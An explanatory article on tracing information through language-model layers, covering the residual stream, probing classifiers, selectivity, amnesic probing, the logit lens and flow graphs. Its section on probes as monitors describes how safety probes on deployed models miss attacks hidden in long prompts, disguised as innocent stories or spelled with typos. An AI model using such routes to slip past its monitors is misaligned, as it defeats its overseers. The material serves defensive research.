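# Tracing tokens through the layers of a language model: flow graphs, sparse features and attribution graphs

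## Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (pieces of text) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then rewrites that vector step by step before the model makes its prediction. The vectors in between result from training rather than human design, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what information they contain and how one leads to the next.

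Much of this work uses two families of methods, probing and tracing. Probing trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the vectors at a single layer. Tracing follows information through several layers towards the output. Researchers often summarise both kinds of result in sentences like "layer 14 encodes the country", which can mean quite different things depending on where the evidence came from. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how the layers fit together.

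### From a prompt to a running sum

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) uses the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", which a model should complete with "Tokyo". Its main test model was GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. That is tiny by current standards, but most later models of the same family differ from it more in details than in overall design.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 entries. A common word and the space before it usually form one token, so this prompt becomes eight tokens. Each token's starting vector is its row in a table called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 medium, this vector has 1,024 numbers. The model adds a second vector to it that marks the token's position.

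The prompt contains "of" twice, and both copies start from the same embedding, differing only in their position vectors. The model predicts "Tokyo" at the last "of", whose starting vector contains no information about Japan or capitals. The information about Japan needed for the prediction must therefore come from another position.

Each layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP, and neither part replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. For the last position $n$ in a model with $L$ layers, the stream ends up as

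$$x_n^{L} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{Attn}_n^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\text{MLP}_n^{l}$$

where $x_n^0$ is the starting vector. In GPT-2 medium that makes 49 terms: the starting vector, 24 attention outputs and 24 MLP outputs.

Every layer adds its output to the same sum, so layer 20 can read directly what layer 3 wrote. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. They multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which measure how much the later layer picks up of what the earlier one wrote. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. They also saw hints of such removal in some neurons and attention heads, which appear to read a piece of information and write its negative.

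Neurons also have to share the residual stream's dimensions. Each layer's MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

### Where to read and what to copy

An MLP works on one position at a time. Only attention can carry anything from "Japan" to the final "of". An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the stream independently of the others. For position $i$, a head computes

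$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The left-hand formula scores every position $j$ up to and including the current one. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $d_h$ is the head's internal width. The right-hand formula takes the vectors at those positions, transforms each with the matrix $W_{OV}$, and adds the results in proportion to the weights. The matrix $W_{QK}$ therefore determines which positions the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them. Researchers call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

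Suppose a head at the final "of" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Japan". The QK circuit has settled the 0.8 and nothing else. The OV circuit settles what arrives: perhaps something that favors Japanese place names, perhaps only the information that the word had a capital letter. Two heads could have identical attention patterns and copy entirely different things. (In the flow graph that Katz and Belinkov draw for this prompt, one attention block takes "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%.)

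Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this division in models with a single attention layer. A head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK half stores the link from "keep" to the current word ("in" or "at"), and its OV half stores the link from "keep" to the next word ("mind" or "bay"), but neither half can store all three words together.

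They also use a thought experiment to justify treating the halves separately. One runs the model once, recording every attention pattern, and then runs it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers (ignoring normalization), the output scores of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so one can split them exactly into contributions. Several tracing methods rely on freezing attention patterns this way, so they take the reading positions as given and cannot explain them.

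Tracing is harder in deeper models. The vectors that the QK circuit compares at layer 10 already contain whatever heads in layers 1 to 9 wrote, so an early head can change which positions a later head attends to. A head can also copy content that an earlier head has already copied. With two layers and one head in each, a token's information has four paths to the output: through the residual stream alone, through either head, or through both. Each further layer doubles the count, so 24 layers would give about 16.8 million paths, not counting those through MLPs.

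### MLPs, normalization and the logit for "Tokyo"

The MLP multiplies the stream by a first matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the MLP's contribution to the stream is the sum of those vectors, each scaled by how active its neuron is. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output vector is what the model adds to the stream when the pattern appears.

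Because of the nonlinear function, we cannot multiply the matrices through an MLP, as we can for attention, to calculate how much of its output came from "Japan". Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis for this reason, and because they found the neurons hard to form hypotheses about. They called the omission a major weakness. Many later methods, including the transcoders behind attribution graphs, were developed to get around the nonlinearity.

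Layer normalization is a smaller complication. Before each attention layer and each MLP, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. (Many newer models skip the subtraction.) Every step except the division is fixed and linear, so researchers can fold it into the neighboring weights. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a large contribution from one component shrinks the share of all the others. Researchers usually record the divisor on the prompt they are studying and treat it as a constant.

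After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary entry. This gives each of the 50,257 tokens a score, or logit. The logit for "Tokyo" is the dot product of the final vector at the last "of" with the "Tokyo" column. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

With the final divisor held constant, the logit splits into the same 49 terms as the stream did. Each term shows how much one component raised or lowered the logit for "Tokyo". Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little and it is safer to compare two. If "Tokyo" scores 2 points above "Kyoto", it is about 7.4 times as probable. The split also counts only what each component writes directly to the output, so a head in layer 5 that supplies crucial input to an MLP in layer 12 may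 get almost no credit.

### Representation, origin and use

A researcher might want to know what the vector at the final "of" after layer 14 represents, where that content came from, or whether the model used it to predict "Tokyo". An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to the others.

Suppose a probe can name the country in the prompt from such vectors almost without error. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation between vectors and labels, and gives no evidence that the model relies on the information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the same point among the field's unsolved problems. The country could sit in directions of the stream that no later layer reads. The probe also doesn't show how the country reached the vector, because the vector is a sum and many different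 sets of terms add up to the same total. Some head may have copied the country straight from "Japan", or one head may have moved it to "city" and another fetched it from there.

Knowing the route does not identify the information that moved along it. If a head at the final "of" reads mostly from "Japan", some information came from that position. But by the middle layers the vector there holds much more than the name of a country, and we cannot determine from the attention weight which part the head used. A later layer may also have cancelled what the head added.

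To test whether the model uses the country information in a vector, a researcher can run the same prompt with "France" in place of "Japan", save the vector at the final "of" after layer 14, and insert it at the same point in the "Japan" run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the model depends on something in that vector. The experiment does not show how the vector encodes the country or how that information got there. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because later components sometimes make up for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. A head can therefore matter in the ordinary run but seem dispensable when someone removes it.

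A persuasive picture of a model's computation may not show what its prediction depended on. Katz and Belinkov, for example, draw detailed graphs of the flow through GPT-2 but say that they used no causal techniques. Their graphs are evidence about what the vectors resemble and how strongly components were active, but they leave open whether the prediction depended on the parts shown.

### Two meanings of "attribution"

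In older work on explaining neural networks, attribution means scoring the inputs. One way is to delete a token and see how far the probability of "Tokyo" falls, and another is to use the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each embedding. Either method gives eight numbers for our prompt, one per token, presumably with a high one for "Japan", but doesn't show what happens in the layers in between. This literature often calls the inputs "features", a word that later tracing work uses for units inside the model. Ferrando and colleagues report that input attribution methods often disagree with one another, and that two of the most popular are provably unreliable at predicting what a model would do if the input were different.

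In an attribution graph, the scores belong to connections between internal units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the edge from unit $s$ to unit $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from its output to the target's input. If the source has activity 2 and the paths add up to 0.5, the edge is 1. The edges into a unit sum to its total input before its own nonlinear step. To make the paths linear, Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention patterns and normalization divisors, so their graphs capture what moved from "Japan" to "of" and leave out why the model read there. They also rebuild the computation out of new units, and they warn that matching the original model's outputs exactly does not guarantee the same mechanism.

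Sharkey and colleagues distinguish research on why a model made a particular decision, in which they include input attribution, from research on how it solves a whole class of problems, which they call mechanistic. Attribution graphs don't fit neatly into either category because they describe mechanisms, but each graph covers only one prompt.

### Circuits and the choice of units

Tracing aims to find circuits. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Its examples often have fewer than a dozen features. Others use the word for sets of attention heads or whole MLPs that jointly perform a task. The definition does not specify what the nodes should be. Neurons, the obvious candidates, often make poor nodes because they can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond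 to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships between meanings. Attention heads have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it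 stored more than two, with some interference that was infrequent because the features were seldom active together. The paper cautions that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Other researchers have since reported signs of superposition in the early layers of a language model. Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove it, though, since a network with more than enough dimensions could also spread each feature over many neurons, and researchers were still debating the question in 2026. If superposition is common, the units of a graph have to be learned before tracing can start, whereas if it is rare, the model's own neurons might be adequate.

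## Probing one layer at a time

To build a probe for the country in prompts like "The capital of Japan is the city of", a researcher first collects a few thousand such prompts and labels each with its country. She runs GPT-2 medium on all of them and saves one vector from each run, for example the one at the last token after layer 14. A linear probe turns this vector $h$ into a probability for every country:

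$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ has one row of 1,024 numbers per country, and $b$ has one number per country. Each row is a direction in the residual stream, and the further a vector points along the row for Japan, the higher Japan's score. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to fit the labels and does not change the language model. With 50 countries the probe has 51,250 adjustable numbers, which is enough to pick up quirks of the training prompts, so the researcher reports its accuracy on prompts she left out of training.

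### Accuracy layer by layer

Repeating this at all 24 layers gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Alain and Bengio measured such curves for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Each probe sorted images into the same set of classes as the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used model for classifying photographs, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw pixels to 77% after the eighth of 16 blocks and 31% after the last.

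The later layers were computed from the earlier ones, so they could not contain more information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the same file's raw bytes. The bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the picture. A probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can extract a property from a layer. Accuracy can be good even before the network is trained. In a small digit-recognition network, layers with random weights reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%.

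Transformers add a complication, because attention can bring new information to a position. Suppose the country probe's score at the last "of" rises from 5% after layer 9 to 90% after layer 14. An attention head between those layers may have moved the country information there, either directly from "Japan" or by way of "city". Or the information may already have been there after layer 9, in a form that no linear classifier could read until an MLP rearranged it. All three could produce the same scores across layers.

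Probes at other positions narrow this down a little. If the country becomes readable at "city" at an earlier layer than at "of", it may have moved from "city" to "of", or it may have reached the two positions independently. Each probe also has its own weights, so the probes at layers 13 and 14 can rely on unrelated directions. Neither probe measures what passed between the two layers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

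Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, that a result such as 87.8% accuracy is hard to judge without a baseline. Researchers have used several, such as always guessing the most common label or training the same probe on a randomized version of the model. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. For example, it can tag parts of speech fairly accurately by identifying the word each vector belongs to and memorizing that word's usual tag.

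Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorization. For example, a probe might label words as noun, verb or other. The control task assigns a random label to each distinct word, so "table" might count as a verb and "of" as a noun wherever they occur. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If probe A scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task, its selectivity is 35 points. If probe B scores 96% and 92%, its selectivity is only 4 points. B is slightly more accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model because it does almost as well on random labels.

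Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 part-of-speech tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which is closer to the input. A small change in accuracy between layers may therefore have little to do with the property the researcher is studying.

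*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but always has the same label in a control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest code that would transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure reflects both the probe's complexity and its accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe built from a prompt scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels leave nothing for the vectors to encode.

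Researchers still use selectivity, sometimes with controls for things other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching a state (inserting it into another run) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

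### Information that the model does not use

An accurate, selective probe can still detect a property that has no effect on the model's predictions. Belinkov attributes this to training the model and probe separately, so the probe's score doesn't depend on the model's own task. He describes a 2021 experiment he worked on, in which every example the model trained on had the same value of some linguistic property. The property could not have helped the model with its task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the model's vectors.

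Control tasks do not help here, because they test the probe rather than the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead erased the property and checked whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on from every vector, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until a probe did no better than guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

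They tested on BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. The table gives results for erasure at the last layer, with the target word visible in the input. Before erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 12.3% | 7.1% |
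| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% |

The probe easily found where phrases start, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing part of speech hurt them far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The result for grammatical relations is less informative than it looks, because erasing them removes 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many ruins its predictions whichever directions are chosen. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word, erasure and random removal both left accuracy at 4.67%.

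They also repeated the erasure at earlier layers. With the words visible, a probe could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but its accuracy did not indicate where erasing part of speech would matter most. The largest effect was at layer 11, where erasure lowered word prediction accuracy by 41 points.

Even if erasing a property does not harm predictions, the model may still use it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word and erased information about where phrases start from the middle layers, predictions changed somewhat. The procedure also removes only what a linear classifier can detect. After they erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it to within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy, so the information must have survived in some other form.

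Another way to test whether the model uses what a probe finds is steering, which means pushing the vector along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. Belinkov cites a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues edited a language model's vectors using a probe for whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. The model then did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model used.

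*Detection Without Correction* (2026) got the opposite result with probes for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). Steering along the probe's direction corrected no errors in any of seven models. This may be because a direction that predicts an error need not contain the missing fact, so I don't take the failure as proof that the models don't use the signal. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations better than the probes did, although a probe could predict an error before the model had written anything.

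### Probes on individual neurons

Erasing a property can take hundreds of directions. If a single neuron tracks the property, switching it off disturbs the model much less. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such neurons with sparse probes, which use at most $k$ neurons from a layer's MLP. When $k$ is small, the probe has little capacity to memorize labels. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

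With $k = 1$, they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single kind of context, such as French text or code written in Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, zeroing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

In early layers, a probe often needed several neurons to detect a property. Three neurons in one layer responded to the phrase "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Their summed activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else that Gurnee and colleagues checked, and they present this as an example of superposition in a real language model. But a probe can also need several neurons without superposition. For example, a probe for athletes might need several because the model has one neuron for each sport.

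A researcher's choice of examples can also make a neuron look more specific than it is. A "politician" probe trained only on politicians' names and random words may simply detect people. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly by the usual summary score, even though titles accounted for less than half of its activity. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare in the data to affect the score.

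### Probes as monitors

AI companies now use probes to screen requests to deployed models. This works as long as the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests differ, and keep differing on requests unlike those in the training data. The model doesn't have to use the property that the probe detects. Probes add very little compute, because the model has to compute the hidden states anyway.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations that could lead to serious harm. Across the test sets, the probes ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models that classify the text, using roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best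 language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes are not good enough to act on alone but could serve as a first filter.

Google DeepMind has used probes in this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A monitor has to turn one score per token into one score per prompt, and the simplest method is to average. That works badly on long prompts. If an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each, the average is −0.999, which is practically the score of harmless code. Taking the highest-scoring token finds the attack, but among a million harmless tokens at least one is likely to score high as well. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured both problems:

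| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe with learned token weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| The same probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
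| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

They settled on the fourth design, which takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Although this probe was trained only on short prompts, it also worked on long ones. However, both the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed many attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Using the probe for most prompts and a language model for the 8% where the probe's output was least certain gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, but the error bars were wide. The results informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

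*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that also begins with a linear probe. The probe scores a conversation while the model is still writing, and its training averages scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd token does not trigger it. It can take in vectors from several layers at once, but it still doesn't measure how one layer affects the next. Suspicious conversations go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of conversations, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%. More than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks produced no single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't measure how good the probe is by itself.

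A probe can fail after the language model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares ways to detect such failures. Suppose an update raises every score by the same amount. The probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones as it did before, so its AUROC does not change, but many more harmless prompts now exceed the old threshold. In the paper's tests, checking the ranking missed most of the damaging updates, while measuring false alarms on a trusted set of harmless prompts, at the threshold in use, caught most of them.

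Small changes to the input can also affect a probe's accuracy. *Latent Undertow* (2026) finds that an ordinary typo sharply changes the direction of the hidden state at the affected token, and that the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. A probe that reads only one position is presumably most at risk when the typo is there. The paper also cites an experiment on four open models in which deliberately misspelling harmful keywords cut probe accuracy from about 95% to about 80%.

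McKenzie and colleagues significantly improved a probe's performance by retraining it with only 32 additional labeled examples from the setting where it would run. With more examples, it outperformed their best prompted language model.

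## Reading hidden states as words and drawing their flow

A probe needs labeled examples. For the question of which token comes next, though, every language model already contains a trained linear classifier, the unembedding matrix at its end. In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist applied this final step to vectors from earlier layers, a method now known as the logit lens:

$$\text{LL}(x) = \text{softmax}(\text{ln}_f(x)\,D)$$

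Here $x$ is any vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, $\text{ln}_f$ is the model's final layer normalization and $D$ is the unembedding matrix. The formula is much like the linear probe for countries, with 50,257 tokens in place of 50 countries. But $D$ comes with the model, so the researcher doesn't need to collect labels or train a probe that might memorize them. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top few tokens.

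The residual stream gives some reason to expect sensible rankings from the lens. In GPT-2 medium, the stream after layer 14 differs from the final vector only by what the last ten layers add. The lens can still fail, because a layer can store information in directions that correspond to no token until a later layer converts them. Katz and Belinkov found that when GPT-2 medium recalls a fact correctly, the lens starts to give the answer a high probability around the middle layers.

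The lens has two built-in limits. Its output is always a list of tokens, so if the top three are "Tokyo", "Kyoto" and "Osaka", the reader has to decide whether the vector represents Japanese cities or a guess at the next word. The output also doesn't reflect the vector's length, because $\text{ln}_f$ rescales every input, so a head that adds almost nothing to the stream can get as clear a label as one that dominates it.

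### Which parts of attention resemble words

Katz and Belinkov applied the lens to the vectors that attention heads compute while processing a prompt. To compare two vectors, they counted how many of their top $k$ tokens were the same:

$$I_k(x_1,x_2) = \frac{\left|\,\text{LL}(x_1)[\text{top-}k] \cap \text{LL}(x_2)[\text{top-}k]\,\right|}{k}$$

They used $k = 50$, so two vectors with 20 top tokens in common score 0.4. Two random vectors score about 0.002. The score does not account for meaning, so "city" in one list and "town" in the other do not count as a match.

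The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset of unfinished factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is". Katz and Belinkov randomly picked 100 prompts from the roughly 8% that GPT-2 medium completes correctly. They later repeated parts of the analysis with unfiltered prompts and with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and saw nearly the same patterns.

In a head's OV circuit, the matrix $W_V$ turns the vector at each position into a "value", and the matrix $W_O$ turns the weighted sum of the values into the head's output. When Katz and Belinkov applied the lens before the multiplication by $W_O$, the top tokens had essentially nothing in common with those of the attention output, the layer's output or the final vector. After the multiplication they did overlap, and the overlap grew with depth, then dropped somewhat in the last layers. This makes sense because before $W_O$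 a head's output in GPT-2 medium has only 64 numbers, which are weights on the rows of $W_O$ rather than a direction in the stream.

They then ranked the heads in each layer by the norm (length) of their output. Only the few largest outputs closely resembled the layer's total attention output. Similarly, within each head, the values with the highest attention scores resembled the head's output, and most of the others hardly did. This is partly because the largest terms in a sum usually dominate it. But the results also suggest that a few terms are often enough to describe an attention layer's output, and the flow graph relies on this.

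The lens worked much worse on queries and keys, the vectors a head compares to determine which positions it reads from. Their top tokens barely overlapped with each other or with those of the values, even when Katz and Belinkov projected them through the QK circuit. They suggest that heads may associate different ideas, so that a key about sports might come with a value about the weather. They also consider that queries and keys may use a separate space, since the model never adds them to the residual stream.

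### Building the flow graph

The graph covers one prompt and follows the vectors at its last token. Katz and Belinkov build each layer as follows:

1. The stream entering the layer is a node, with an edge to a node for its normalized version.
2. From there, edges lead to a query for each head, from each query to the keys at all positions so far, and from each key to the value at the same position.
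3. The values lead to their head's output. The outputs of all heads lead to the neurons of $W_O$ (its rows), and these lead to the attention output.
4. The attention output joins the stream. A separate edge takes the old stream past the attention part.
5. In the MLP, the normalized stream leads to the neurons of the first matrix, each of which leads to its counterpart in the second. Their sum joins the stream, which enters the next layer.

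Each edge has a score. Where the model multiplies a vector by a number, the score is that number, such as the attention weight on a value or the activation of a neuron. Where the model adds vectors, each edge's score is the norm of its vector. These scores measure the size of a multiplier or vector, while an edge's weight in an attribution graph measures how much one unit adds to another's input.

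Even for GPT-2 small, the complete graph has many thousands of nodes, so Katz and Belinkov prune it. They keep every head, but only the keys and values with the highest attention scores, the $W_O$ neurons with the largest coefficients, and the MLP neurons with the highest and lowest activations. They also remove nodes left with no edges. Each remaining node is labeled with its top token under the logit lens and colored by how highly it ranks a target token, usually the model's answer. Wider edges have higher scores.

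### "Tokyo" in the graph

For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", Katz and Belinkov show an attention block that raises the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%, as measured by the lens. The block's input has "London" as its top token after normalization, so at this point the model seems to be predicting a capital city, but not yet the right one. The two heads with the largest outputs are labeled "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". A value from the position of "Japan" has top tokens much like those of the final answer. The block also has a highly active $W_O$ neuron whose tokens are far from "Tokyo", but its coefficient is negative, so the model subtracts it.

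Unlike a probe's accuracy, the graph hints at the route the information took. At least some of it seems to have come straight from "Japan" rather than through "city". But the graph follows only the last position, so it has no nodes for what happened at "Japan" in earlier layers. "Capital" comes before "Japan" in the prompt, so an earlier head may already have combined the two at "Japan", which would explain why the value resembles "Tokyo" rather than just Japan.

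A second example shows how a user would trace a graph. GPT-2 small completes "Buenos Aires is the capital of" with "Argentina". Layer 8 raises that token's probability from under 1% to about 63%. The widest edge leads back to head 11, whose top token is "Argentina", and from there to a value at the position of "Aires", whose top four tokens are "Aires", "Argentine", "Argent" and "Argentina". Nobody removed head 11 to see whether the answer changed, so this source is plausible but untested.

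### Comparison with a known circuit

Katz and Belinkov could compare a graph with causal results in one case. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had already found which heads do this by intervening on the model. These included "Name Mover" heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, and "Negative Name Movers", which reduce the score of "Mary".

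Katz and Belinkov found both Name Movers and a Negative Name Mover in their graph of the same prompt. The Name Movers have "Mary" among their top tokens, and the Negative Name Mover, in layer 10, ranks "Mary" last in the entire vocabulary. The graph also shows that this head gets its content from the value at "Mary", a detail missing from Wang and colleagues' table of head effects. Katz and Belinkov claim only that the graph could speed up such experiments, not replace them. They knew which heads to look for, so the match does not show how often a researcher starting from the graph alone would pick the wrong ones.

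A label can also be misleading. In the same layer, the top token of the attention output is "John", and "Mary" has only about 2%, so a reader who looked only at the label would probably conclude that the layer favors "John". But after the model adds this output to the stream, the probability of "Mary" is almost 93%.

### Normalization and neurons that are always active

Katz and Belinkov also used the lens to study layer normalization, which researchers usually think of as keeping numbers in a manageable range. They averaged the stream over their prompts and compared its top tokens before and after the normalization that precedes attention. In layer 15, the ten most likely tokens before normalization included "the", "not" and "a". Afterwards, those three were no longer in the top ten, and "subsidiaries", "combining", "downtown" and "Redmond" were. Katz and Belinkov conclude that normalization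 filters out function words and lets more specific words through. The effect varies by layer. In layer 13, "the" and "not" fell but stayed in the top ten, and in layer 23 the tokens that fell most included "English", "India" and "Russian".

The change must come from the learned scale and shift, because the lens repeats the other normalization steps anyway. But folding the scale and shift into the next weight matrices would remove the filter from the lens's output without changing the model's computation. It seems safer to say that attention gives less weight to the directions of function words than to say that normalization removes them in a separate step.

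While browsing graphs, Katz and Belinkov noticed MLP neurons that were active on almost every prompt. In each layer from 18 to 23, at least one of the 4,096 neurons ranked among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons have unusually large output vectors, but under the lens they spread probability widely over the vocabulary, and at least one per layer favors function words. Katz and Belinkov call them regularization neurons and suggest that they act like a constant added to the stream.

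If that is right, pruning by activation will nearly always keep these neurons in the graph, even though they may do little to decide between "Tokyo" and "Kyoto". The tool marks such cases by drawing sums in lighter grey when their token distribution is closer to uniform. Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that the graph could also mislead by leaving out less active neurons, since they cannot rule out that these play a role. They tested only GPT models with English prompts, mostly about facts, and left causal tests to later work.

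### Following the flow through every position

*InTraVisTo* extends the flow diagram to all positions of the prompt. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, had to adapt the logit lens first, because it assumes that early and late layers can share one decoding matrix. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, but Llama and Mistral use two different ones. Early layers are easier to read with the embedding matrix and late layers with the unembedding matrix, so the tool blends the two according to depth:

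$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) W_{\text{in}}^{\top} + \frac{l}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

At layer 8 of 32, the mixture is three quarters embedding and one quarter unembedding. Like the original lens, it needs no training.

To draw the flow, the tool starts at the prediction and works down. At each addition, it splits the flow between the two vectors according to their norms. For attention, the share is

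$$s_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\lVert \delta_{\text{attn}} \rVert}{\lVert \delta_{\text{attn}} \rVert + \lVert x \rVert}$$

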